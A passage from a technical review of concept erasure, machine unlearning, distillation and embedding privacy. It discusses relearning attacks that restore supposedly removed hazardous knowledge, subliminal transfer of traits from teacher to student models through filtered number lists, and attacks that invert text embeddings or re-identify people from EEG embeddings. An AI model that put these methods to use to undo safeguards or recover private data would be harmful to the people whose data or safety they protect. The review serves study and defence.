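In the earlier hospital example, where diagnosis and age group agree for 90% of patients, β is 0.8. A score that averages 1 with the condition and 0 without it, whatever the patient's age, averages 0.9 for older patients and 0.1 for younger ones. One way to make these equal is to lower every older patient's score by 0.4 and raise every younger patient's by 0.4:

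| Average score | Over 65 | 65 or under |
|---|---|---|
| With the condition | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Without the condition | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| All patients in the age group | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The score alone no longer gives a linear predictor any information about age. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the age groups now differ by 0.8, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can use the score to infer age. The diagnosis also becomes harder to predict from the score, because the gap between the two largest groups, older patients with the condition and younger patients without it, has shrunk from 1 to 0.2.

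Nonlinear erasure doesn't avoid the conflict. If a representation is fully independent of the attribute, the same argument applies to every function of it, so the representation must either contain nothing about the task or leak the attribute among inputs with the same task label. For example, the best zero-leakage code for this hospital outputs a blank only for patients whose diagnosis and age group agree, so anyone who knows that a patient has the condition can tell from a blank that the patient is over 65. On average, the code reveals 0.27 bits about age to someone who knows the diagnosis.

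*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes SPLINCE, which adds to LEACE the condition that the covariance between the representation and the task label must not change. This preserves the linear signal about the task, so by the theorem it must also leave conditional leakage when the task and attribute are associated. SPLINCE may help an existing classifier that nobody plans to retrain. But for an attribute with two values, SPLINCE and LEACE discard the same direction, so a linear classifier retrained without restrictions on its weights makes the same predictions with either method.

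### Erasing within each task label

He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE, which uses the LEACE formula but has P keep the directions in which the attribute varies among inputs with the same task label. With a two-valued task and attribute, there are at most two such directions, one for each task label. Removing them gives the attribute groups equal averages within each task label on the data used for fitting. The groups' overall averages can still differ to the extent that their mix of task labels differs. Fitting requires the task and attribute labels for each example, but applying the transformation does not.

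The researchers tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the X-rays with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. The main results, all in AUROC, used representations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays:

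| Test | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Finding the tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Finding the lung problem, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Finding the lung problem, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The true diagnosis alone predicts whether a patient had the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. The attack on the LEACE representations scored 0.804, so they pass a common check, which is that an attacker does no better than the diagnosis alone would allow. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still predict who had a tube with an AUROC of 0.771, so the representations were leaking treatment history that the diagnosis does not reveal.

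LEACE also did the kind of damage the theorem predicts. A linear classifier ranked X-rays showing a collapsed lung and a tube above X-rays showing neither about 95% of the time before erasure, but only 61% of the time after. For collapsed lungs without a tube, the figure fell only from 89% to 81%. Task-conditional LEACE avoided about three quarters of the overall loss for linear classifiers, with almost the same conditional leakage. Neural networks lost little accuracy with either method, but they could still detect the tube, since neither method protects against nonlinear attackers.

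Part of the remaining leakage might come from estimating averages on one set of patients and applying them to another. To separate this from the effect in the theorem, the researchers fitted both erasers on the same representations they released. Linear attackers who knew the diagnosis then scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 after the task-conditional version. The conflict is therefore real, but it accounts for only a small part of what a nonlinear attacker can exploit.

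A third method made the tube easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis, raising the neural network attacker's AUROC within a diagnosis by 0.07 to 0.14, depending on the model, compared with no erasure. The method predicts each representation from the attribute and subtracts the prediction, which removes the overall difference between patients with and without a tube. Most of that difference came from the diagnosis, so subtracting it separated patients with the same diagnosis according to whether they had a tube.

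The hospital results cover only one attribute and one task, and few patients had a tube without a collapsed lung. Each round of testing had only 34 such X-rays to test on and about 100 to fit the eraser. The CelebA photos provide a broader test. After LEACE, attackers who knew the task label had an average AUROC between 0.86 and 0.90, and 92% to 97% of the original conditional leakage remained.

Task-conditional LEACE helped less on these photos, because most of the 85 pairs were only weakly associated. For the third of pairs with the strongest associations, it avoided about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused when linear classifiers compared photos from different attribute groups. Averaged over all pairs, the improvement did not pass the statistical test the researchers had set in advance. But they could predict quite accurately from the original representations how much LEACE would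 hurt linear classifiers, so a designer can estimate this before choosing a method.

### Which leakage to prevent

Conditional leakage is the better target when the recipient is supposed to learn the task label. A clinic that receives representations for detecting collapsed lungs will learn who has one, so it can guess who probably had a tube. Removing that association makes the diagnosis harder to read and hides nothing from a clinic that already knows the diagnosis. An audit that ignores the task label would also have favoured the wrong method for the X-rays, because it scores LEACE above the task-conditional version even though the two leak about equally within each diagnosis.

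In speech, the words correspond to the diagnosis, so the question is whether the code reveals anything about the speaker beyond what the words reveal. We can test this roughly by comparing the code with a system that converts speech to text and back. But even if an attack does no better on the code than on the text system, the code may still reveal something extra, as in the X-ray example.

Total leakage matters when nobody should be able to guess the attribute, even from the task label. If a diagnosis nearly always implies a stigmatized treatment, a hospital that wants to keep the treatment secret has to make the diagnosis less specific or withhold it. Total leakage can also be the right measure for fairness. If past discrimination influenced the task labels, an eraser that preserves everything those labels imply about gender will also preserve the effects of that discrimination.

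The choice also depends on what else an attacker knows. Task-conditional erasure accounts for only one task label, so a recipient who also has a patient's medical history or postcode may extract more. If the attacker can train a neural network, neither version of LEACE is enough. Obliviator and the reconstruction method are stronger against such attackers, but they are designed to hide the attribute from someone who doesn't know the task label. He et al. offer no nonlinear eraser for conditional leakage, but suggest restricting access to the data or using legal agreements where nonlinear attacks are a concern.

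## Removing knowledge from a model's weights

Concept erasure edits the representation of each input so that a particular label is hard to predict from it, while unlearning edits the model's weights. The target of unlearning may be a news article, facts useful for making biological weapons, or the ability to multiply, and training stores it in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. The attacker is also stronger, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further.

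The ideal result of unlearning is the model that training would have produced without the unwanted data. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) call this model an oracle in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Training an oracle from scratch is usually too expensive, so most unlearning methods start from the finished model and aim to approximate the oracle.

Part of the bottleneck argument applies strictly to model weights. Suppose the training data contain a random password. The model's outputs depend on the password only through the weights, so by the data processing inequality, they cannot contain more information about it than the weights do. Neither can a second model trained only on those outputs.

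The argument applies only by analogy to an ability such as multiplication. The rules of multiplication are not uncertain, so they have no entropy, and a model that can add could work them out without seeing an example. The important measure is how much data and computing power an attacker needs to restore the ability, which can't be expressed in bits of information.

### Suppressed outputs

Most unlearning methods train the model to do badly on a forget set, which contains examples of the unwanted knowledge, while maintaining its performance on a retain set. The model may then stop giving the unwanted answers while its inner layers still compute them.

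Training can hide a fact by adjusting W, the weights in a language model's last layer, while leaving the hidden representation R unchanged. This layer computes one score for each possible next token (a word or word fragment), V = WR + b, and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. So if moving R in some direction changes all the scores equally, information stored in that direction has no effect on the output.

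*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) builds a theorem on this mechanism, with a lower bound on the information in R and an upper bound on the information in the output. The upper bound is less informative than it looks because it concerns what the output reveals to someone who already has the prompt. In the paper's setup, the prompt fully determines R, so that quantity is zero for every model, whether or not it has undergone unlearning.

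Their experiments are better evidence. They trained new output layers, or probes, on the hidden representations of unlearned models, using 80% of the questions in the forget set, and tested them on the rest. When asked what year a party took place, one unlearned model answered 2004, but a probe on its 28th layer gave the correct year, 2005. The comparison would be stronger if it included a model that had never seen the articles, since a trained probe can guess some answers correctly.

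Relearning tests use a different attack, in which the tester briefly trains the unlearned model on a little relevant data and measures how much knowledge returns. Reisizadeh and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model that had memorized news articles. The scores below measure how closely the model's continuation of an article matches the real one, where 100 means the two are identical. The original model scored 56.3.

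| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After 75 steps of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 |

NPO and SAM appeared to remove the articles, but 75 training steps restored almost three quarters of the original score. The researchers' own method, PARS, trains the model against probes on its hidden layers, much as adversarial training does for speech codes. PARS resisted this recovery best, but the model still regained almost half of its original score.

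Some of this recovery must have been new learning rather than stored knowledge, because two of the models ended up above the original's 56.3. The attack retrained the models on part of the same forget set that the test used.

A fairer test is to retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and ask it about others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares methods by accuracy on such held-out facts. Retraining on unrelated text gives even clearer evidence. If a model recovers a password after training on text that reveals nothing about it, the password must have been in the weights. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) cites several studies in which training on data with little connection to the forget set reversed unlearning, and includes an attack using 1,000 examples from the retain set.

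Retraining can also repair general damage. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a model treated with one method appeared to regain 16.5 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous questions after retraining. But the method had badly damaged the model, and retraining also raised its general accuracy from 26.3% to 54.5%, so the gain is weak evidence that the hazardous knowledge had survived. On three of the four models tested, the methods that looked best before retraining allowed the most accuracy on hazardous questions to return afterward.

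Newer methods do better. *RepSelect* (2026) measures how far answer probabilities remain below the original model's after an attack, across 15 combinations of model and dataset. Its reduction was 4 to 40 times as large as the best competing method's. However, the competing methods achieved very little, and on one dataset RepSelect's reduction was only 13% per token. That would leave a 50-token answer with about a thousandth of its original probability, which would stop exact repetition but not necessarily a paraphrase.

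### An explicit bottleneck loss

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Representation Unlearning*, apply an information bottleneck to unlearning directly. They leave a trained image classifier unchanged and insert a small extra layer f just before its final layer. Training f minimizes

L = ½ E‖z_r − f(z_r)‖² + (β/2) E‖z − f(z_f)‖²,

where z_r is the representation of an image to retain, z_f that of an image to forget, and z that of any training image. The first term keeps retained images where they are. The second is smallest when f sends every forgotten image to the average of all representations. Almudévar and Ortega derive both terms as upper bounds on mutual information, for a representation with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The first covers what f loses about retained images, and the second what its output reveals about forgotten ones.

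The method works well for forgetting whole classes. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy on five forgotten classes fell from 71.2% to 0.2%, while accuracy on the others fell only from 73.8% to 73.4%. On the largest dataset tested, the method was 233 times as fast as retraining from scratch.

The method was less effective at removing individual images. The researchers had it forget a random tenth of the training data, then measured how accurately an attacker could tell whether an image had been in the training set. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's accuracy fell from 58.0% to 57.7%, compared with 54.2% for a model retrained without those images. On CIFAR-100, it did not fall. The method closed more than half the gap to the retrained model only on the largest dataset.

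Sending all forgotten images to one point hides which of them the model received, but if no retained images land nearby, the point still reveals that the image was one of the forgotten ones.

The larger limitation is that the knowledge stays in the weights. Anyone who has the model can delete the extra layer, so the method protects only a model that users reach through a company's servers, as Almudévar and Ortega acknowledge. They suggest training the whole network with the same loss but have not tried it. *CAP* (2026) uses a bottleneck objective as a reward for generating prompts that make a language model withhold knowledge, but an attacker with the weights can leave out the prompt.

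### Distillation as a bottleneck

Distillation trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. If the teacher has learned to suppress some knowledge, the student should have little opportunity to acquire that knowledge from the teacher's outputs. The outputs then act as a bottleneck between the teacher's weights and the student's.

Lee and colleagues first tested whether perfect outputs are enough to show that knowledge has been removed from a model's weights. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle on text in both languages until the two gave nearly identical predictions. They trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the oracle in the same way.

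All three models now appeared equally unable to handle Korean. The researchers retrained each on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, at ten different learning rates, and recorded the attacker's best result. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the student that had started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle. The same pattern appeared when the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

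Two models with almost the same outputs can therefore differ greatly in what they can easily relearn. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) constructs an example in which two models have identical outputs, but one step of training restores different amounts of the forbidden ability. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, by one of the distillation paper's authors, explains that the structure behind the ability is still there, so training can most easily restore the ability by reconnecting that structure.

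In practice there is no oracle to imitate. The procedure that Lee and colleagues call Unlearn-and-Distill replaces it with an ordinary unlearned model:

1. Apply a standard unlearning method to the original model, using a small labelled forget set.
2. Create a student with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Train the student to match the unlearned model's probabilities on the original, unlabelled training text.

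The student relearned much more slowly than the unlearned teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. Its resistance to relearning depends on the quality of the teacher. The best arithmetic teacher had 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. A worse one, with 62% and 6.8% on the same tasks, produced a less resistant student. *DUET* (2026) also found that a teacher damaged by excessive unlearning passed on its poor general knowledge without making the student forget effectively.

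The channel between teacher and student is wide. For each position in the text, the student receives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of numbers. In these experiments the student also received the Korean text as input, so the data processing inequality does not rule out its learning Korean. But training did little to teach it Korean, because the loss rewarded it only for copying a teacher whose predictions on Korean were useless. As with AutoVC, the removal depends on what training rewards, not on a limit to how many bits the channel can carry.

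Training a student from scratch takes as many steps as training the original did. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model, a method they call UNDO. The student's initial weights are

θ = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets how much of the unlearned model to destroy. At α = 0 the student is an exact copy, and as α rises it needs more training to recover but resists relearning better. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing power and labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

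Those results come from models with 100 to 300 million parameters. Lee and colleagues also tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion. UNDO slowed relearning, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 55% to 49% at α = 0.25. At α = 0.6, which had worked well on the small models, it fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues blame insufficient training, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training. That is plausible, but UNDO's advantage remains unproven at this scale.

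*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes a variant that takes less compute, in which a teacher trained on filtered data is distilled into an existing 7-billion-parameter model. The oracle experiment gives reason to doubt that this removes the student's old knowledge, since the bilingual model still knew Korean after learning to imitate an ideal teacher. The paper's robustness test is also mild, because it retrains the student on school mathematics rather than on the hazardous biology.

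### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is a further reason for caution about distillation. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a teacher can pass on a preference through seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal, and the teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators, train a student, which is a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, and ask it for its favourite animal. In one test, the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

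The filter removes words but hardly limits how much information the lists can carry. A three-digit number can carry almost 10 bits, so 10,000 lists of ten numbers can carry nearly a million bits. Naming one animal out of a thousand takes only about 10 bits, so the lists have ample room for a small attribute, as a speech code with spare capacity does.

A short calculation suggests why shared initial weights help the student pick it up. Suppose the teacher's weights are the base model's plus a small change Δ that includes the preference. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about JΔ, where the matrix J contains the effect of each weight on each output. A student that starts from the base model and takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The component of this step along Δ is proportional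 to

ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. Whatever the inputs are about, the student moves towards the teacher's weights or at least not away from them. The calculation doesn't show that the preference itself will transfer, since Δ may include other changes. It also gives no reason to expect transfer to a student that starts from different weights.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model, that differed in their initial weights, the order of their training data, or both. They compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers:

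| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared initial weights are evidently not necessary, but they make the effect much stronger. In larger models, transfer between model families may disappear. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction for the three animals tested.

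Much of the signal in Pythia models came from how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained. In OLMo models, 5% to 36% remained, so the signal there depended more on the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

Giving the student different initial weights from the teacher did not consistently prevent transfer when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its sampled text. This transfer is easier to explain, because even if a text never mentions bears, the teacher assigns a probability to "bear" at every position, and the student copies it. When Tang and colleagues restricted training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed animal names from them, transfer dropped sharply, though some remained between copies of the same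 model.

The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it largely vanished if the student's system prompt differed between training and testing, and disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the model. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all of Pythia's weights, so the adapter is not essential.

Abilities as well as preferences can pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a task that no training text could have covered. They then trained a student on the teacher's word lists and answers to ordinary questions, with all digits removed. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula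 fitted to the task.

This worked only when the student received the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest tokens. When a student received only the sampled text, it learned to answer with four numbers, but its answers explained none of the variation. Reducing the channel's rate thus blocked the skill but not the much simpler format. Sampled text was enough to strengthen an ability the student already had. Accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) reports a similar gain in programming, of 5.3 percentage points over a closely matched control.

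These teachers displayed the trait or ability when asked, whereas an unlearned teacher suppresses it, so the experiments do not show that suppressed knowledge leaks in the same way. They do show that checking the subject matter of a teacher's outputs is not enough. A developer who distils an unlearned model therefore has good reason to start the student from unrelated random weights. UNDO loses some of that protection because its student keeps a shrunken copy of the teacher's weights. Sending sampled text instead of probabilities would further limit the information the student receives, but would probably slow training.

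It may also be possible to remove a trait after the student is trained. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) look for a change in the student's weights that recurs across different datasets from the same teacher. This let them find and suppress animal preferences without knowing the trait in advance.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering the data before training requires no teacher. The strict argument applies again, because a model cannot contain a password that appears nowhere in its training data. But the developer has to examine the whole corpus and train the model from scratch, and a filter may miss relevant documents or leave enough related material for the model to infer what is missing.

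*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training meant to teach them hazardous biology. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text did not bring the knowledge back, but it weakened some safeguards added after training.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, compared filtering with other defences, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of the corpus, and trained models of up to a billion parameters on the rest. In their own method, every 50 training steps they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to bring each billion-parameter model to the prediction error of an unfiltered one:

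| Defence | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Unlearning after training added little to filtering, while suppression during training multiplied the attacker's work by 20. General prediction error was almost the same as for the unfiltered model, but performance on biology questions fell somewhat more than with document filtering alone.

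Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training data, and 0.10 million is far less than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, though the two studies measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up its vocabulary and style, which probably takes far less data than learning the facts needed to answer questions. After a longer attack, the suppressed model still scored lower on medical questions than the document-filtered one, but by then it was no better protected than the token-filtered one.

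The comparison also distinguishes resistance to relearning from the amount of information in the weights. The suppressed model took 20 times as much data to retrain as the document-filtered model, even though its weights may well contain more information about the removed documents. It was trained on them as examples of what not to predict, while the document-filtered model was never trained on them.

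## Sharing embeddings and outputs in place of private data

An organization can share what its model computes without sharing its data or the model itself. A hospital might send a research partner embeddings of brain recordings, the lists of numbers a pretrained network produces from the recordings. In model partitioning, a device such as a phone might run the first layers of a network on a photo and send the result to a server that runs the rest. People often assume that sharing only a compressed version of the data protects the people the data describe.

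Whether sharing embeddings or outputs protects the private data depends on the attack. An attacker may try to reconstruct the original recording, photo or text (input recovery), or to learn only one fact about it, such as who the person is (attribute inference). An embedding or output can block input recovery and still allow attribute inference, because a single fact takes far fewer bits to encode than the whole input.

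### How far compression prevents recovery

Suppose a code has R bits and there are M equally likely inputs. An attacker who sees only the code can make at most 2ᴿ different guesses, so the chance of guessing the exact input is at most 2ᴿ/M. With a 64-bit code and 2¹⁰⁰ possible images, that chance is at most about one in 69 billion, regardless of computing power. But the same code could still identify anyone alive, since that takes only about 33 bits.

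The bound stops helping when the attacker has a short list of candidates. If a record belongs to one of a million known patients and the attacker can run the encoder on all their records, 20 bits can be enough to find the right one. Approximate recovery may also take far fewer bits than exact recovery.

Samuelson, an executive at Integrated Quantum Technologies, makes much stronger claims for compression in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026). Samuelson proposes training an encoder for a prediction task, keeping it with the private data, and exporting only its codes. On images of handwritten digits, the encoder reduces 784 pixels to two numbers, or 64 bits. A simple classifier identifies the digit from those two numbers with 98.6% accuracy, compared with 92.4% from the raw pixels.

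The central proof uses a theorem from topology. If inputs fill an open region of a space with D dimensions, no continuous function can send them all to different points in a space with fewer dimensions. Some inputs must therefore share a code, and nobody can tell from the code which of them produced it. This argument is correct, but Samuelson applies it to real data, which are separate points that don't fill a region. A continuous function can easily send three points in a plane to three different points on a line, and the same is true of a million patient records. The proof also doesn't show that the code hides an attribute such as diagnosis, since all the inputs that share a code may have the same diagnosis.

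Samuelson also argues that an attacker who doesn't know how many features the original data had faces infinite uncertainty, even if larger numbers of features are exponentially less likely. But if each extra feature adds 32 bits of uncertainty and is half as likely as the one before, the extra features add only 64 bits on average.

Samuelson also tested the method on eight datasets. In the recovery attack, a decoder trained on matched pairs of codes and records never beat a constant guess, such as the average image, by a statistically significant margin. This is weak evidence, because the decoder failed to find improvements that must have been possible. On the digits, a decoder could have identified the digit from the code and output the average picture of that digit, which is closer to the truth than the average of all ten. On two other datasets, the decoder did far worse than the constant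 guess, although it could have learned to output that guess.

Attribute inference succeeded on two of the eight datasets. A classifier could tell odd numbers from even ones about 86% of the time using the digit codes, and could recognize upper-body garments more than 99% of the time using the codes for clothing pictures. Both attributes follow directly from the task label, so a code that is good for the task has to reveal them. The odd-or-even attack could have been right at least 98.6% of the time if it had identified the digit first. Samuelson acknowledges this kind of leakage and recommends preventing anyone from linking the codes to outside records.

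### Text embeddings and hidden states

Language models can preserve a discrete input completely in a fixed number of dimensions. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) studies the map from prompts to hidden states, the vectors a model computes internally at each position in the text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that this map sends different prompts to different hidden states under certain conditions, all of which GPT-2 meets. The hidden states therefore determine the prompt and contain all the information it contains about any attribute.

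The attacker still has to find the prompt efficiently. In models like GPT-2, the hidden state at each position depends only on the text up to that point. An attacker who has the model and the hidden states at every position can therefore recover the first token by trying the whole vocabulary, then fix it and move on to the second. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a 100-token prompt takes at most about 5 million trials, while trying every combination of tokens would be infeasible. The result assumes exact hidden states, and rounding them or releasing only some makes recovery harder.

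Commercial text embeddings usually summarize a whole passage in one vector, and attackers can often invert these too. The standard attack, vec2text, trains one model to make a first guess at the text and another to correct it. *ctELM* (2026) describes how the corrector compares the embedding of the current guess with the target embedding and changes words to bring the two closer. After enough rounds, the attack can recover short texts accurately.

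Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tried this on three embedding models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. The attack worked best on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, where it recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. This model's embeddings are hardly a bottleneck for such short texts. An embedding of the standard 1,536 numbers, each stored in 32 bits, can hold about 49,000 bits, while 80 characters take 640 bits even without compression.

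Exact recovery is a strict test, and Elaasar and Lopes point out that their results don't measure how often an attacker learns a sensitive attribute. That could happen much more often than exact recovery, because a guess with one wrong word counts as a failure even if it names the right disease. Longer texts are probably harder to recover exactly, but they may also mention more sensitive facts.

According to *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026), adding Gaussian noise to embeddings defeats standard inversion attacks without much harm to the embeddings' usefulness, but an attacker can train a network to remove some of the noise before inverting the result. The network can do this because embeddings of real text follow patterns that random noise does not. The attacker needs only noisy embeddings to train the network, because a statistical formula can estimate its error without the clean ones.

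*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) surveys attacks that reconstruct text from embeddings and finds that all of them require either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. Keeping the model private therefore helps, but a company that uses a commercial embedding model gets little protection because anyone can pay to query the same model.

### Features that reveal more than the task

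Song and Shmatikov (2019) gave an early warning about attribute inference in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They trained networks for simple tasks, such as telling men from women in photographs, and assumed that an attacker could see the final layer of features. The attacker could also run the encoder on labelled examples and train a classifier on the results to predict another attribute.

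They compared unprotected features with two defences. One was adversarial training. The other was the loss from Moyer and colleagues, which penalizes both the rate and the attribute. The penalty on the rate had a hundred times the weight of the other, so this version was close to an ordinary noisy bottleneck. The table gives the attacker's accuracy on three datasets:

| Task | Attribute | Guessing | No defence | Adversarial training | Bottleneck |
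|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face | Which person | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 10.6% |
| Indoor or outdoor | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 2.3% |
| Which person | Two faces from the same photo | 68.5% | 88.0% | 70.0% | 82.0% |

The bottleneck worked well on the scenes, reducing task accuracy only from 91.4% to 89.8%. The remaining leakage may be unavoidable, since knowing that a scene is indoors rules out about half the scene types and makes a correct guess about twice as likely. Knowing a person's gender also narrows down their identity, but not enough to explain an identification accuracy of 10.6%. On the third dataset, the bottleneck reduced task accuracy from 77.3% to 29.6% and still left most of the leakage. A stronger rate penalty reduced leakage on all the datasets tested but could prevent the network from learning its task.

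Song and Shmatikov also tried a more elaborate attack. They trained a separate network to predict the attribute, then learned to convert the protected features into that network's features before classifying them. On the face data, this raised the attacker's accuracy from 10.6% to 16.4% against the bottleneck, and from 30% to about 40% against adversarial training.

In the experiment with race, the researchers trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then used their features to predict race in a test set with four races. Accuracy was between 60.8% and 62.0%, almost the same as with a mixed training set. Always guessing the most common race would have given 42.5%. Adversarial training could not have removed race from these features, because every face in the training data would have had the same race label.

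Balancing the training data doesn't prevent this leakage either. In *CutClean*, Magliolo, Pastore and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognize blond hair on photographs in which hair colour was unrelated to a private attribute. A linear classifier still predicted that attribute from the network's features with 87.6% accuracy. Training against such classifiers and then removing 60% of the network's channels reduced the classifier's accuracy to 62.7%, while accuracy on hair colour fell only from 91.8% to 90.3%. The test used the same kind of linear classifier as the defence, so a nonlinear attacker might well do better.

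### Identifying people from brain recordings

*Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (Tai, 2026) audited embeddings from three foundation models for EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Developers train such models on many recordings so that others can reuse the embeddings for tasks such as detecting sleep stages.

The audit measures identification with BPID@1, the share of recording segments that an attacker assigns to the right person. In one version, the attacker averages each known person's embeddings and assigns every new embedding to the person with the nearest average. The main test of a model called BIOT included 20 people and gave a score of 0.916, compared with 0.05 for guessing. When the released representation had only 16 dimensions, the score was still 0.773. If that test also included the same 20 people, Fano's inequality implies that the representation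 leaks at least 2.6 of the 4.3 bits needed to identify a person among them.

Sixteen numbers at ordinary precision can hold 512 bits, so this result is not surprising. Tai also proves that if an attribute occupies d directions of the embedding, and a linear bottleneck with d or more dimensions preserves those directions, a linear decoder can recover the attribute, provided the rest of the embedding doesn't interfere.

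The score covers only attackers who already have embeddings on file for the people they want to identify, so the audit doesn't show that a stranger's identity can be recovered. The known and new segments also came from the same recording sessions, so some matches may reflect how the electrodes were placed that day. Leaving a gap in time between the two sets reduced BIOT's score from 0.916 to 0.816, but a test on another day would be more convincing. On a sleep dataset with 13 people, embeddings from a different model, LaBraM, gave a score of only 0.20.

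The audit also tested whether an attacker could recover the strength of different frequencies in the brain signal. The score was the correlation between the decoded and true values, minus the best correlation achieved with random or shuffled embeddings. For BIOT, it was about 0.86 when the attacker had trained on other segments from the same people, and about 0.48 for new people. Frequency strengths relate to a person's state, though they may not be sensitive by themselves. Using LaBraM embeddings, a simple classifier distinguished between five sleep stages in new people with 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common stage.

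Noise hid identity much better than it hid the frequencies. At the highest noise level tested, BIOT's identification score fell to 0.26, while the frequency measure was still 0.345. Tai suggests that many parts of the embedding carry the same frequency information, which would let a decoder combine them and cancel some of the noise. An audit of identity alone would have overstated the protection the noise gave.

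Keeping one encoder's labelled data secret may not help much either. Tai trained a frequency decoder on one model's embeddings and used a linear map to apply it to another's. The decoder worked on new people for all six ordered pairs of the three models, with gains of 0.24 to 0.44 over the controls. But fitting the map required embeddings of the same recordings from both models, so an attacker without access to the second encoder could not have fitted it.

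### Scores behind a one-word answer

A company that shares no embeddings may still share its model's output scores. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three vision-language models and asked for a one-word answer on whether a particular object was present. A yes or no can carry at most one bit, but the model's scores for all possible tokens, called logits, can carry far more.

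The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell from these scores whether the picture contained a person, leaving out any questions about people. The results below are for Qwen3-VL-8B, with accuracy averaged over pictures with and without a person, so that 50% is chance:

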